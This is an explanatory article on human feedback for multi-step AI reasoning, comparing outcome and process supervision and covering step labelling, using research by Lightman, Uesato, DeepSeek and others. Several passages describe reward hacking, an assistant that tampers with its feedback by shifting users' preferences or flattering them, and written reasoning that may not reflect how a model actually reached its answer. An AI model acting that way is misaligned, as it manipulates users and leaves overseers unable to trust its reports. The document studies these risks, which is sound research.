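# Collecting human feedback on multi-step AI outputs

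## Multi-step outputs and how one early error spreads

A large language model, an AI system that generates text, usually answers a hard question by writing out intermediate working before it gives a result. This working is called a reasoning chain. People called annotators judge the chain by following written instructions. A step is the smallest part they judge separately, and in mathematics it is often a single line. Human judgement is expensive, so developers collect it for a sample of outputs and use it to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how annotators would judge an output. Developers can use these predictions to pick the best of many candidate answers, or as the reward when they train the first model further.

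Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used both methods to train reward models on mathematics problems. For the outcome reward model (ORM), a program compared each final answer with the known one. For the process reward model (PRM), they saw no simple way to automate the feedback, so they had people label solutions line by line.

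### One wrong line in a class average

Lightman and colleagues include a solution by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to an easy problem. The task is to find the mean test score for a class of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100.

The model starts with the correct method, which is to add up the scores and divide by the number of students. It includes a note that multiplication avoids adding 80 twenty times, and it writes the correct sum. It then tries to simplify the sum with the distributive property, the rule that a·b + a·c equals a·(b + c), and makes an error at the seventh step.

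| What the model writes | Right for this class? | Follows from the line above? |
|---|---|---|
| 80·20 + 90·8 + 100·2 | yes | yes |
| 80·(20 + 1) + 90·8 + 100 | no | no |
| 80·21 + 720 + 100 | no | yes |
| 1680 + 720 + 100 = 2500 | no | yes |
| 2500 / 30 = 83.33 | no | yes |

One of the two scores of 100 has become 80, which lowers the total from 2520 to 2500 and the mean from 84 to 83.33. The model makes no further mistakes when it multiplies, adds and divides, but its final answer is still wrong.

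The seventh step is the first error, the earliest step that is wrong. The lines below it contain inherited errors, which follow correctly from a line that was already wrong. Labelling schemes differ on whether to mark such lines as mistakes. The model was able to solve this problem and reached the right answer in 93.5% of its attempts. In this attempt, it made the error while rewriting a sum that it could have calculated directly.

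### How errors compound

Longer chains have more steps where a slip of this kind can occur. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.97, errors at different steps are independent, and the answer is right only if every step is right. A 20-step chain then comes out right with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%. This falls to 22% at 50 steps and under 5% at 100. For a 20-step chain to come out right 90% of the time, the model would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

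*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a general formula for how errors compound. If each step has an error rate of ε, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The proof requires that errors are independent and that the answer is right exactly when all N steps are right.

Under the same assumptions, with a 3% chance of error at each step, 20-step chains that contain an error have their first one between steps 9 and 10 on average. About ten later steps depend on it, so an annotator who reads such a chain to the end spends about half the effort on work that could no longer succeed.

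Researchers have long used a version of this argument against language models in general, with tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time) in place of steps. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) call the argument widely cited but reject its conclusion. They argue that the reliability of a long output depends on a few decision points and that the tokens in between add little risk. A longer output would therefore be about as reliable as a shorter one if it had no more decision points.

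Independence is the easier of the two conditions to test, and it does not hold. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models lose track of a state that changes from step to step 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. This clustering has a limited effect on the final answer because the higher rate applies only after the chain already contains an error. The chance that a chain stays free of errors depends only on the lower rate. At 3.1% per step, that chance is 53% over twenty steps.

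The clustering of errors in some problems has a larger effect. The generator that solved the class-average problem in 93.5% of attempts solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1%. If half of all chains have a step accuracy of 99.5% and the other half 94.5%, the average is still 97%, but about 61% of 20-step chains come out right, compared with 54% if every chain has the average accuracy. The share is higher because more of the errors fall in chains that would have failed anyway.

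The other condition, that one wrong step spoils the answer, fits the class average well but newer models badly. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of steps before answering, try approaches, abandon them and recheck their earlier steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps feed into which in 1,260 chains from five models, three of them reasoning models. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps played no part in reaching the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

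Many repairs happened immediately. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and a finished answer about 6 times. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the share of correct statements rose from 64% to 84%. These figures depend on another language model's judgments of which steps were valid. The three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) are open-weight systems no longer at the frontier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems, but the newest models probably still correct themselves.

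Agents, which are models that act through software tools, give a more direct test of the formula. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. It also measured how often each model completed the subtasks singly, and compared the product of those rates with the models' actual success on the chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% over 20 subtasks. Its actual rate was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that at least some model could finish, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost the same.

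Part of this gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so an agent could skip or fail some of the others without penalty. The typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 tool calls, which suggests that many of these chains were effectively shorter than 20 subtasks. The rest of the gap probably arises because a model that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the later subtasks too. The benchmark does not separate the two effects.

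Its failures also differ from the class average. On the same 20-subtask chains, 77% of failed runs reached the correct final state but then reported the result wrongly, although nearly all of those cases came from two of the simulated environments. Success still falls with length, from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on the long chains. The 54% calculation is therefore a fair reason to worry about long outputs, but it doesn't predict well how often they will fail.

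### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An error can also leave the final answer unchanged. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a DeepMind model trained only to get final answers right. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day.

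The model first calculates 3·2 = 6 masks a day, which is correct. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets 12, the correct answer. A check of the final answer gives the solution full marks, even though the sentence that should justify the last multiplication is nonsense.

Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad, and the model dates from 2022. Current models rarely write such sentences, but they still reach right answers through false steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the limit of what AI systems can answer. They recorded separately whether the final answer was right and where the first false step occurred.

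Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no errors in the reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error in the reasoning. About one right answer in six therefore came from a solution with an error. Checking only final answers would have passed 24 of the 107 solutions that contained an error. These solutions may have reached the right answer through memorisation, a lucky guess or a mistake whose effect cancelled out later. The count of 24 is less certain than it looks, because the lead author decided 16 of those labels when the physicists' labels disagreed with a second set produced by AI models.

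A solution can also lack a proper argument without containing any false step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. The solution never uses the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but every line may be true, so an annotator who looks only for errors might find nothing to mark.

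Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. Among answers that earned credit, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model. Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to flag the shortcuts and tested it on 300 solutions that experts had labelled. They call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found. That seems too strong, because the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had passed. If both rates held everywhere, the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts wherever the true share was below about 30%. False alarms at that rate can't explain such a steep rise with difficulty, but they make the figures for individual models less reliable.

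### Locating the error and trusting the judge

A wrong final answer doesn't show where a chain went wrong, and a chain can contain errors even if its final answer is right. In either case, someone has to look for the first error, which is laborious even when the mathematics is simple, as in the class average example. An annotator who checks each calculation on its own will confirm that 80·21 is 1680, that the three numbers add up to 2500, and that a thirtieth of 2500 is 83.33. To find the mistake, the annotator has to compare the seventh step with the sum before it.

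On harder material, experts who agree that a solution is faulty often disagree about where the error is. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently label the same 18 physics solutions, which covered six questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, and 43% on the exact step of the first error, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. The sample is small, but the drop is large. The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and then gives it up. The team eventually decided to count false claims made during such an attempt as errors, but not the act of abandoning it.

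The judge can also be wrong, and each further step adds another chance of a mistake. Lightman and colleagues show an incorrect solution that their reward model accepted. In the problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds one ball of each of five colours, into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways for the two bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as those around it. There are actually ten ways, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

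Reference answers can also be wrong. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how many human judges must see an error before it counts. Uesato and colleagues had two annotators check solutions whose final answers were right. For one model, the annotators found at least one wrong step in an average of 12.4% of these solutions. Both annotators saw an error in 2.1% of the solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%.

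## Judging the final answer or judging each step

A program can check a huge number of final answers with almost no human effort, while people have to spend time labeling steps. The results of two studies of mathematics, from 2022 and 2023, seem to conflict on whether step labels lead to more right answers, but they conflict less on whether the labels lead to sounder reasoning.

### Grade-school problems

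Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. To train an ORM, they sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems and labelled each solution by its final answer, producing about 680,000 labelled solutions. To train a PRM, they had annotators mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. They took these solutions from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, to make the most of the annotation budget.

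They tested the reward models by reranking. A language model trained to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions produced 96 solutions to each test problem. The reward model scored each solution, and the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score was selected. This answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of only about nine problems out of 1,319. Both did much better than a majority vote among the 96 solutions, which was wrong on 22.3%.

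Uesato and colleagues also had annotators look for wrong steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model. Some of these models had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts according to a reward. For this training, the researchers sampled many attempts, kept those with a right answer or a high score, and trained the model to imitate them.

| How the model learned | What picks the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
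|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

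Uesato and colleagues emphasise the contrast between a rate of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based model. They conclude that sound reasoning requires process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. However, the model with the 12.4% rate started from five worked examples in its prompt. Another model, which first imitated the human solutions and then trained on final answers, had a rate of 3.7%.

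Their conclusion still holds, because a human-written solution shows the model every step and is therefore also process supervision. But most of the improvement then comes from the written solutions and the reranking, and little from the 9,856 step labels. Replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered the rate from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in 200, which is much smaller than the annotators' disagreements.

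Sounder reasoning also made the scores more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. When the models could decline the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and about threefold for the model trained only on final answers.

### Why the outcome model agreed with the step labels

Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM only on final-answer labels, but its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They measured this on 162 solutions with 913 steps.

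Part of the difference comes from how an ORM learns. Each step of a solution gets the label of the final answer, so in the class-average solution the six correct steps before the error would all be labeled wrong. The model can't predict the error from those six steps alone, so it will probably give them a high score, which matches the step labels but not the outcome label. This can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the last step of each solution.

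They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. If so, the ORM had learned to check steps roughly without any step labels. This would explain why reinforcement learning on its scores led to far fewer reasoning errors than reinforcement learning on the final answers (5.5% against 12.4%).

Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics of this kind, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. If a bad step often helps to get a good result, an ORM would not learn to mark it down. For instance, an assistant that flatters its users might get better satisfaction ratings, and an ORM trained on those ratings would learn to favour flattery.

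### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH set of competition problems, and collected many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested reward models by best-of-N, sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. On 500 held-out problems with N = 1,860, the PRM chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew as N increased.

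The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics tests. It got 72.9% of them right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of 100 random samples per problem. For the PRM's set, Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that looked convincing but had a wrong answer, because they expected to learn more from them. An ORM trained on that set alone would have seen too few right answers. They tried adding random solutions to the set, but the ORM did no better.

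A fair comparison needed the same solutions with different labels, and paying people to produce them would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large PRM in place of the annotators. A small model generated between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and they labelled each set of solutions in three ways:

- the large PRM judged the steps
- the large PRM judged only whether the solution as a whole was correct
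- a program checked the final answer

They then trained small reward models on each version and compared them by best-of-500. The models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, followed by those trained on the large PRM's judgements of whole solutions, then those trained on the final-answer check. The final-answer check gives full marks to right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but this explains only part of the advantage of step labels, because they also beat the large PRM's whole-solution judgements. The rest presumably comes from showing the reward model where the error is.

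The experiment keeps the number of solutions equal, but not the cost of labelling them. When a program can check final answers, someone could label far more solutions that way for the cost of a few step labels. The large-scale comparison is closer to that choice. The PRM did better there with about a tenth as many solutions, but it required 800,000 human labels.

### Do the two studies conflict?

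Lightman and colleagues note that they used a more capable base model, harder problems and much more human feedback than Uesato and colleagues. They attribute the different results mainly to the amount of feedback. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision becomes the better of the two as the number of labels grows.

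The numbers in the earlier study fit this explanation. Uesato and colleagues had over 400 outcome-labeled solutions for each step-labeled one. Their PRM also started from the trained ORM's weights, so the comparison measured what 1,560 annotated solutions could add to an ORM that already agreed well with the step labels. The gain of 0.7 percentage points is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about what a larger step-labeled set would have achieved.

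The model's capability seems to matter less, since step labels also helped the small models, which were trained with about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4. Problem difficulty is harder to rule out. The small-scale experiment varied the amount of data only on MATH, so we can't tell whether 75,000 annotated solutions would have helped on grade-school problems. The number of samples also differed, with Uesato and colleagues choosing among 96 solutions and Lightman and colleagues among as many as 1,860, where the PRM's lead was widest. The amount of feedback is probably the main reason for the different results, but these two studies can't establish that it is the only one.

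### Reinforcement learning without step labels

In 2025, the focus shifted from choosing among a model's answers to training the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable results. Programs compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against test cases. The reward gave equal weight to correct results and to using the right format, and did not otherwise depend on how the model reasoned.

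For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method turned the reward r of each solution into an advantage A, which measures how much better the solution did than the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Each solution earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all 16 solutions use the required format and four reach the right answer, those four each have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the correct lines of a failed solution become less likely along with the wrong one. Over many attempts, though, correct lines appear more often in successful solutions, and the model can learn from the difference.

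R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, which shows that a model can make very large gains without step labels. Step labels might still have helped, but DeepSeek didn't report a matching run with them.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. These models were prone to reward hacking during large-scale training, where the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. They also needed retraining, which took computing power and complicated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* applies both reasons to ORMs as well as PRMs, so both favor a program over a learned judge wherever a program can check the output.

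DeepSeek's objections to step judgements in particular come from an early attempt to use PRMs, which it abandoned. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Human annotators face both problems too, as the disagreements about the first error in the physics study showed.

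For requests with no checkable result, DeepSeek still used learned reward models. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### What the theory proves

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that under certain conditions a longstanding argument for step labels is wrong, or at least exaggerated. The argument is that a single reward at the end of a long chain contains too little information. They consider a dataset of n trajectories, each with H steps and only a total reward. The learner fits a reward for every step so that the rewards in each trajectory add up to its observed total, then uses these fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them.

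Their main theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can misjudge a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error in the policy's expected total reward is at most

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation. Earlier analyses often needed a similar ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger.

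Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. Random choices follow that path once in 2^20 attempts on average, so the new policy is about a million times as likely to produce the whole trajectory. But if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for single steps is only 2. Outcome labels are then enough to judge the policy with far less than a million times as much data.

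The proof assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, that the total is the sum of the step rewards, and that the data cover the situations the new policy will meet. The last assumption is the problem for language models, because when a model generates one token at a time, the situation is all the text written so far, including every earlier choice. In the example, this makes the ratio at the last step about a million again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method, and note that their bounds help more in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same situation.

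The result also ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, H. To keep the error bound fixed, n has to grow with H³, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be much lower, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" can still allow a large difference in practice.

The theorem is also limited because it measures success only by total reward. If that reward is a correct final answer, the face-mask solution is a complete success despite its nonsensical second sentence. The theorem weakens the argument that step labels are needed to get right answers, but it doesn't cover whether the steps leading to those answers are valid.

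### A comparison from 2026

When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. Step scores could help by separating attempts that went wrong early from those that nearly succeeded. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested this by using step scores only for problems where every attempt failed.

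Training on final answers alone raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. Training on step scores from a standard process reward model (PRM), which had been trained on human labels, gave an average of 59.0%, slightly below the starting point. The paper's own reward model, which learns from both step and outcome labels and accounts for later steps that correct an error, reached 65.4%.

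The combined method's lead of 2.4 percentage points over final answers alone comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. The score there rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five benchmarks taken together, the combined method was slightly behind.

Gan and colleagues also trained their reward model with each kind of label on its own:

| Labels used in training | Picking the best of N solutions | Finding errors in solutions | Reinforcement learning |
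|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2% | 61.6% |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |

Outcome labels alone were almost as good as both kinds together for picking solutions. For finding errors, the combination was clearly better than either.

The first column goes against the result of Lightman and colleagues. The step labels came from a random fifth of PRM800K, about 15,000 solutions, or roughly ten times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. If only the number of labels mattered, step labels should have done better here.

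The weak result has other possible explanations. The solutions in PRM800K came from a 2023 model, but the reward model had to judge solutions from several newer models. The annotators also stopped at the first error, so their labels contain no examples of a model recovering from a mistake. There were more outcome labels, and another language model had filtered out doubtful cases. The comparison is better evidence against relying on a small, old set of step labels than against step labels in general.

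### Outputs without an answer to check

All of these results depend on problems with a known answer. A proof has no separate answer to check, because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes will end with that statement, so a grader who compared only the last lines would pass them all and has to check the steps to tell whether a proof is correct.

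Lightman and colleagues note that the lack of an easy final check also affects the cost of labelling. Without one, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake. An annotator who marks a whole proof right or wrong has therefore already done most of the work of step labelling, and recording where the error occurs adds little. Step labels cost much more than outcome labels only where a program can label the outcomes.

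The exception is a proof in a formal language, which software can check line by line. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original question meant.

Other outputs have a checkable result that leaves out something the user needs. Uesato and colleagues mention answers to factual questions, which are hard to rely on without seeing their sources, and teaching, where the explanation is the point. By contrast, outcome supervision suits computer chip layout much better than judging each step, because power consumption and area are easy to measure, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

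### The safety argument

Some researchers favour process supervision even when outcomes are easy to measure. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in a 2022 post, *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. Uesato and colleagues cite it for the concern that models trained only on results may adopt strategies that people find hard to understand. They add an argument about tampering, in which a system corrupts the feedback it learns from.

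Their example is an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly and learns from their total satisfaction. It can raise the total by helping users better, or by shifting their preferences towards things that are easier to provide, so that they give higher ratings later. Training on the total rewards both, because an early action gets credit for all the ratings that follow it.

Under process supervision, a person evaluates each action separately, and that evaluation alone determines the action's reward. Training therefore no longer rewards the assistant for changing what a user will want next month, though the assistant might still do so by accident.

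This protection depends on how developers use the step scores. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they trained on PRM scores, so later scores could not raise the reward for an earlier step. If a developer adds up the scores over the trajectory, training again rewards early actions that make later evaluators more generous. Even when each step is a separate episode, the model has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

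The alternative is to keep outcome supervision and penalise tampering whenever someone notices it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only when people can detect the tampering, and that gradual influence on a user's preferences is very hard to detect.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, since it was safer and also worked better. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up for a safer method. The evidence for this claim was limited. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the generator with it, so they didn't test whether such training makes a model's reasoning sounder. When Gan and colleagues did train a model with a standard PRM, it did worse than one trained on final answers alone, although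 their test used step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an example of a small positive tax. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

There are two serious objections to the safety argument. One is that people have to understand each step. If annotators mark down whatever they can't follow, the model learns to stay within what they can follow, even where a better method exists. Similarly, DeepSeek chose unrestricted training partly because it expected human reasoning patterns to limit what the model could discover. Uesato and colleagues accept that process supervision needs better human understanding to compete in general, and suggest help from AI systems, experts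 and training. People worried about safety may use the method to avoid rewarding steps that nobody understands, but other developers may not accept the loss in performance.

The other objection is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the computation happens inside the network and that the text need not describe it, which matters most where a system might have reason to deceive. Training on the text can also change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. How much this matters depends on the output. A proof is valid or invalid whatever happened inside the model, and a payment made by an agent goes through whatever reasoning led to it. But if the aim is to learn why a model recommended something, steps labeled as good show only that the model gave an acceptable reason.

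### Choosing between them

Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome supervision where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process supervision elsewhere. In practice, outcome labels are the better choice when a program or a quick inspection can check the result, the steps taken to reach it don't matter, and the model succeeds at least occasionally. For a school tutor, the steps matter even if every answer is correct. On a very hard problem, the model may never succeed, and step labels are then worth trying, though the evidence that they help is still weak.

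For step labels to be useful, annotators must be able to follow the steps and largely agree about them, and the labelled solutions should resemble those the model now produces. There must also be enough labels to improve on an ORM, which may already have learned to recognise many bad steps. If both the result and the reasoning matter, the most promising approach so far is to label outcomes by program on a large scale and add human step labels for a smaller share. When no program can check the result and no annotator can follow the steps, neither method gives a reliable label.

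## Dividing an output into steps and choosing the labels

Collecting step labels requires deciding where one step ends and the next begins, and what a label should record. It is harder to decide how to label the steps that follow a mistake. In the class-average solution, changing only the rule for those steps can raise the share of steps labeled correct from 43% to 93%.

### Ways to divide an output

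Solutions are easiest to divide when a model has already written them in steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line. They showed the base model a few worked examples, had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with a correct final answer and trained the model on them once. This training was meant to teach only the format. A program could then split every solution at the line breaks. The class-average solution has 14 such steps, each about a sentence long.

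A developer who can't train the generator can ask for steps in the prompt. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, using puzzles in which the solver follows clues to match, for example, four dieters to their diets and the weight they lost. The models marked their steps as asked, but they also determined how much each step contained. In one GPT-4 solution, the fourth step had three sentences, and only the second was wrong.

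Tyagi and colleagues therefore had annotators split the steps into sentences, which works on any model's text. The annotators then divided each sentence into a premise, which the sentence takes as given, and a conclusion, which it derives. If a sentence began with "so" or "therefore", its premise was the previous conclusion. To keep the task simple, each sentence could have at most one premise and one conclusion. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method on altered versions of famous logic puzzles, for which models tend to repeat the original puzzle's solution.

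A premise often comes from much further back than the previous sentence. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to the earlier steps it uses. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

- the set is enough to verify the step
- without any one of its members, the set is no longer enough

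In the class-average solution, step 7 (the false rewriting) depends on step 5 (the correct sum), and step 8 depends only on step 7. An annotator who had these links would know to compare step 7 with step 5.

Language models can identify the links between steps. When Mukherjee and colleagues showed models all the earlier steps and asked which ones the current step used, the larger models found roughly 90% or more of the premises. Asking about each pair of steps separately takes 91 questions for a 14-step solution, and it mostly gave worse results because the models also counted indirect connections.

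Mukherjee and colleagues then had models check steps for errors, given either the whole solution so far or only the premises. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B detected 61% of newly made errors from the full text and 75% from the premises. For inherited errors, the figures were 12% and 58%. Much of the gain on inherited errors comes from simple tracking. Once steps are linked to their premises, a program can mark a step as inheriting an error whenever one of its premises is wrong, whereas a model reading the full text has to infer this.

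The method also raised more false alarms. On MATH solutions with right answers, the same model's accuracy fell from 96% with the full text to 78% with the premises. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five. The links could plausibly help human annotators too, but the study didn't test this.

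Long reasoning is harder to divide. Developers often split it at blank lines, but Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that this breaks up connected thoughts and leaves too many pieces to label. They removed the line breaks from about 2,000 long solutions, had a language model divide the text again, keeping related sentences together, and trained a generator on the result. The generator's solutions to MATH problems averaged 5,376 tokens in about 13 steps. Each step was therefore roughly 410 tokens, the length of a long paragraph, compared with a single line in the class-average solution.

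### Steps that are too coarse or too fine

When a step is coarse, one label covers several claims. Yang and colleagues include a model's solution to a problem about finding the second fastest of five runners. Step 5 correctly gives Evelyn's speed as 4.5/1.25 = 3.6, but gives Briana's as 4/2.5 = 0.625 instead of 1.6. The whole step counts as wrong, and the label doesn't show which calculation was wrong to a reward model trained on it.

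Coarse steps also make a model look less accurate. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a step with five claims contains an error 14% of the time.

Very short steps often contain nothing to judge. In the class-average solution, steps 9 and 12 only mention that a calculator would help. They take the annotator's time and raise the share of correct steps without improving the solution.

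Dividing an output into small steps can also make it harder for annotators to agree on where an error is. Step 6 proposes simplifying the sum with the distributive property, and step 7 applies the property incorrectly. One annotator might mark step 6 as the error because the sum didn't need simplifying, while another might mark step 7 because it contains the false equation. If the two lines were a single step, the annotators would agree. Such disagreements may be common, since in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, many disagreements about the first error were between choices only one step apart.

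A sensible step is one checkable claim, together with the words that introduce it. For an agent, the natural step is often one action and the tool's output.

The exact division matters less if the only aim is to pick a finished answer. Yang and colleagues used their reward model to choose among ten solutions to each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The solutions came from a different generator and were split either at blank lines or at words that signal second thoughts, such as "reconsider". The chosen solution was correct for 15 problems with the first method and 16 with the second.

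### What a label records

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to identify only the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if nobody could reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The first condition covers false statements, even harmless ones, such as the claim in the face-mask solution that there are two days in a day. The second covers bad decisions that aren't false statements, such as a plan to divide the total score by the number of different scores. A harmless detour, such as step 6 of the class-average solution, would not count as a major mistake.

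Lightman and colleagues used three labels but describe them in two ways. In the main text of their paper, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous. It might be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In their account of the annotators' instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only easily verified calculations. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

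These descriptions can lead to different labels. The remarks about calculators are neutral under the instructions because they are harmless and make no progress, but they are not ambiguous. Step 6 is a poor but valid suggestion, so it fits the main text's description of neutral. But an annotator who followed the instructions and found the step unreasonable would have to mark it negative, which would move the first error from step 7 to step 6.

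The instructions also tell labelers to mark a correct step as negative if its calculation is hard to check. This discourages coarse steps, but it means a step labeled negative isn't always wrong.

A neutral label lets developers decide later how to score doubtful steps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead told unsure annotators to lean towards marking an error if the reasoning looked questionable. That should catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. The annotators also wrote a short justification for each decision, which helps anyone reviewing the doubtful cases.

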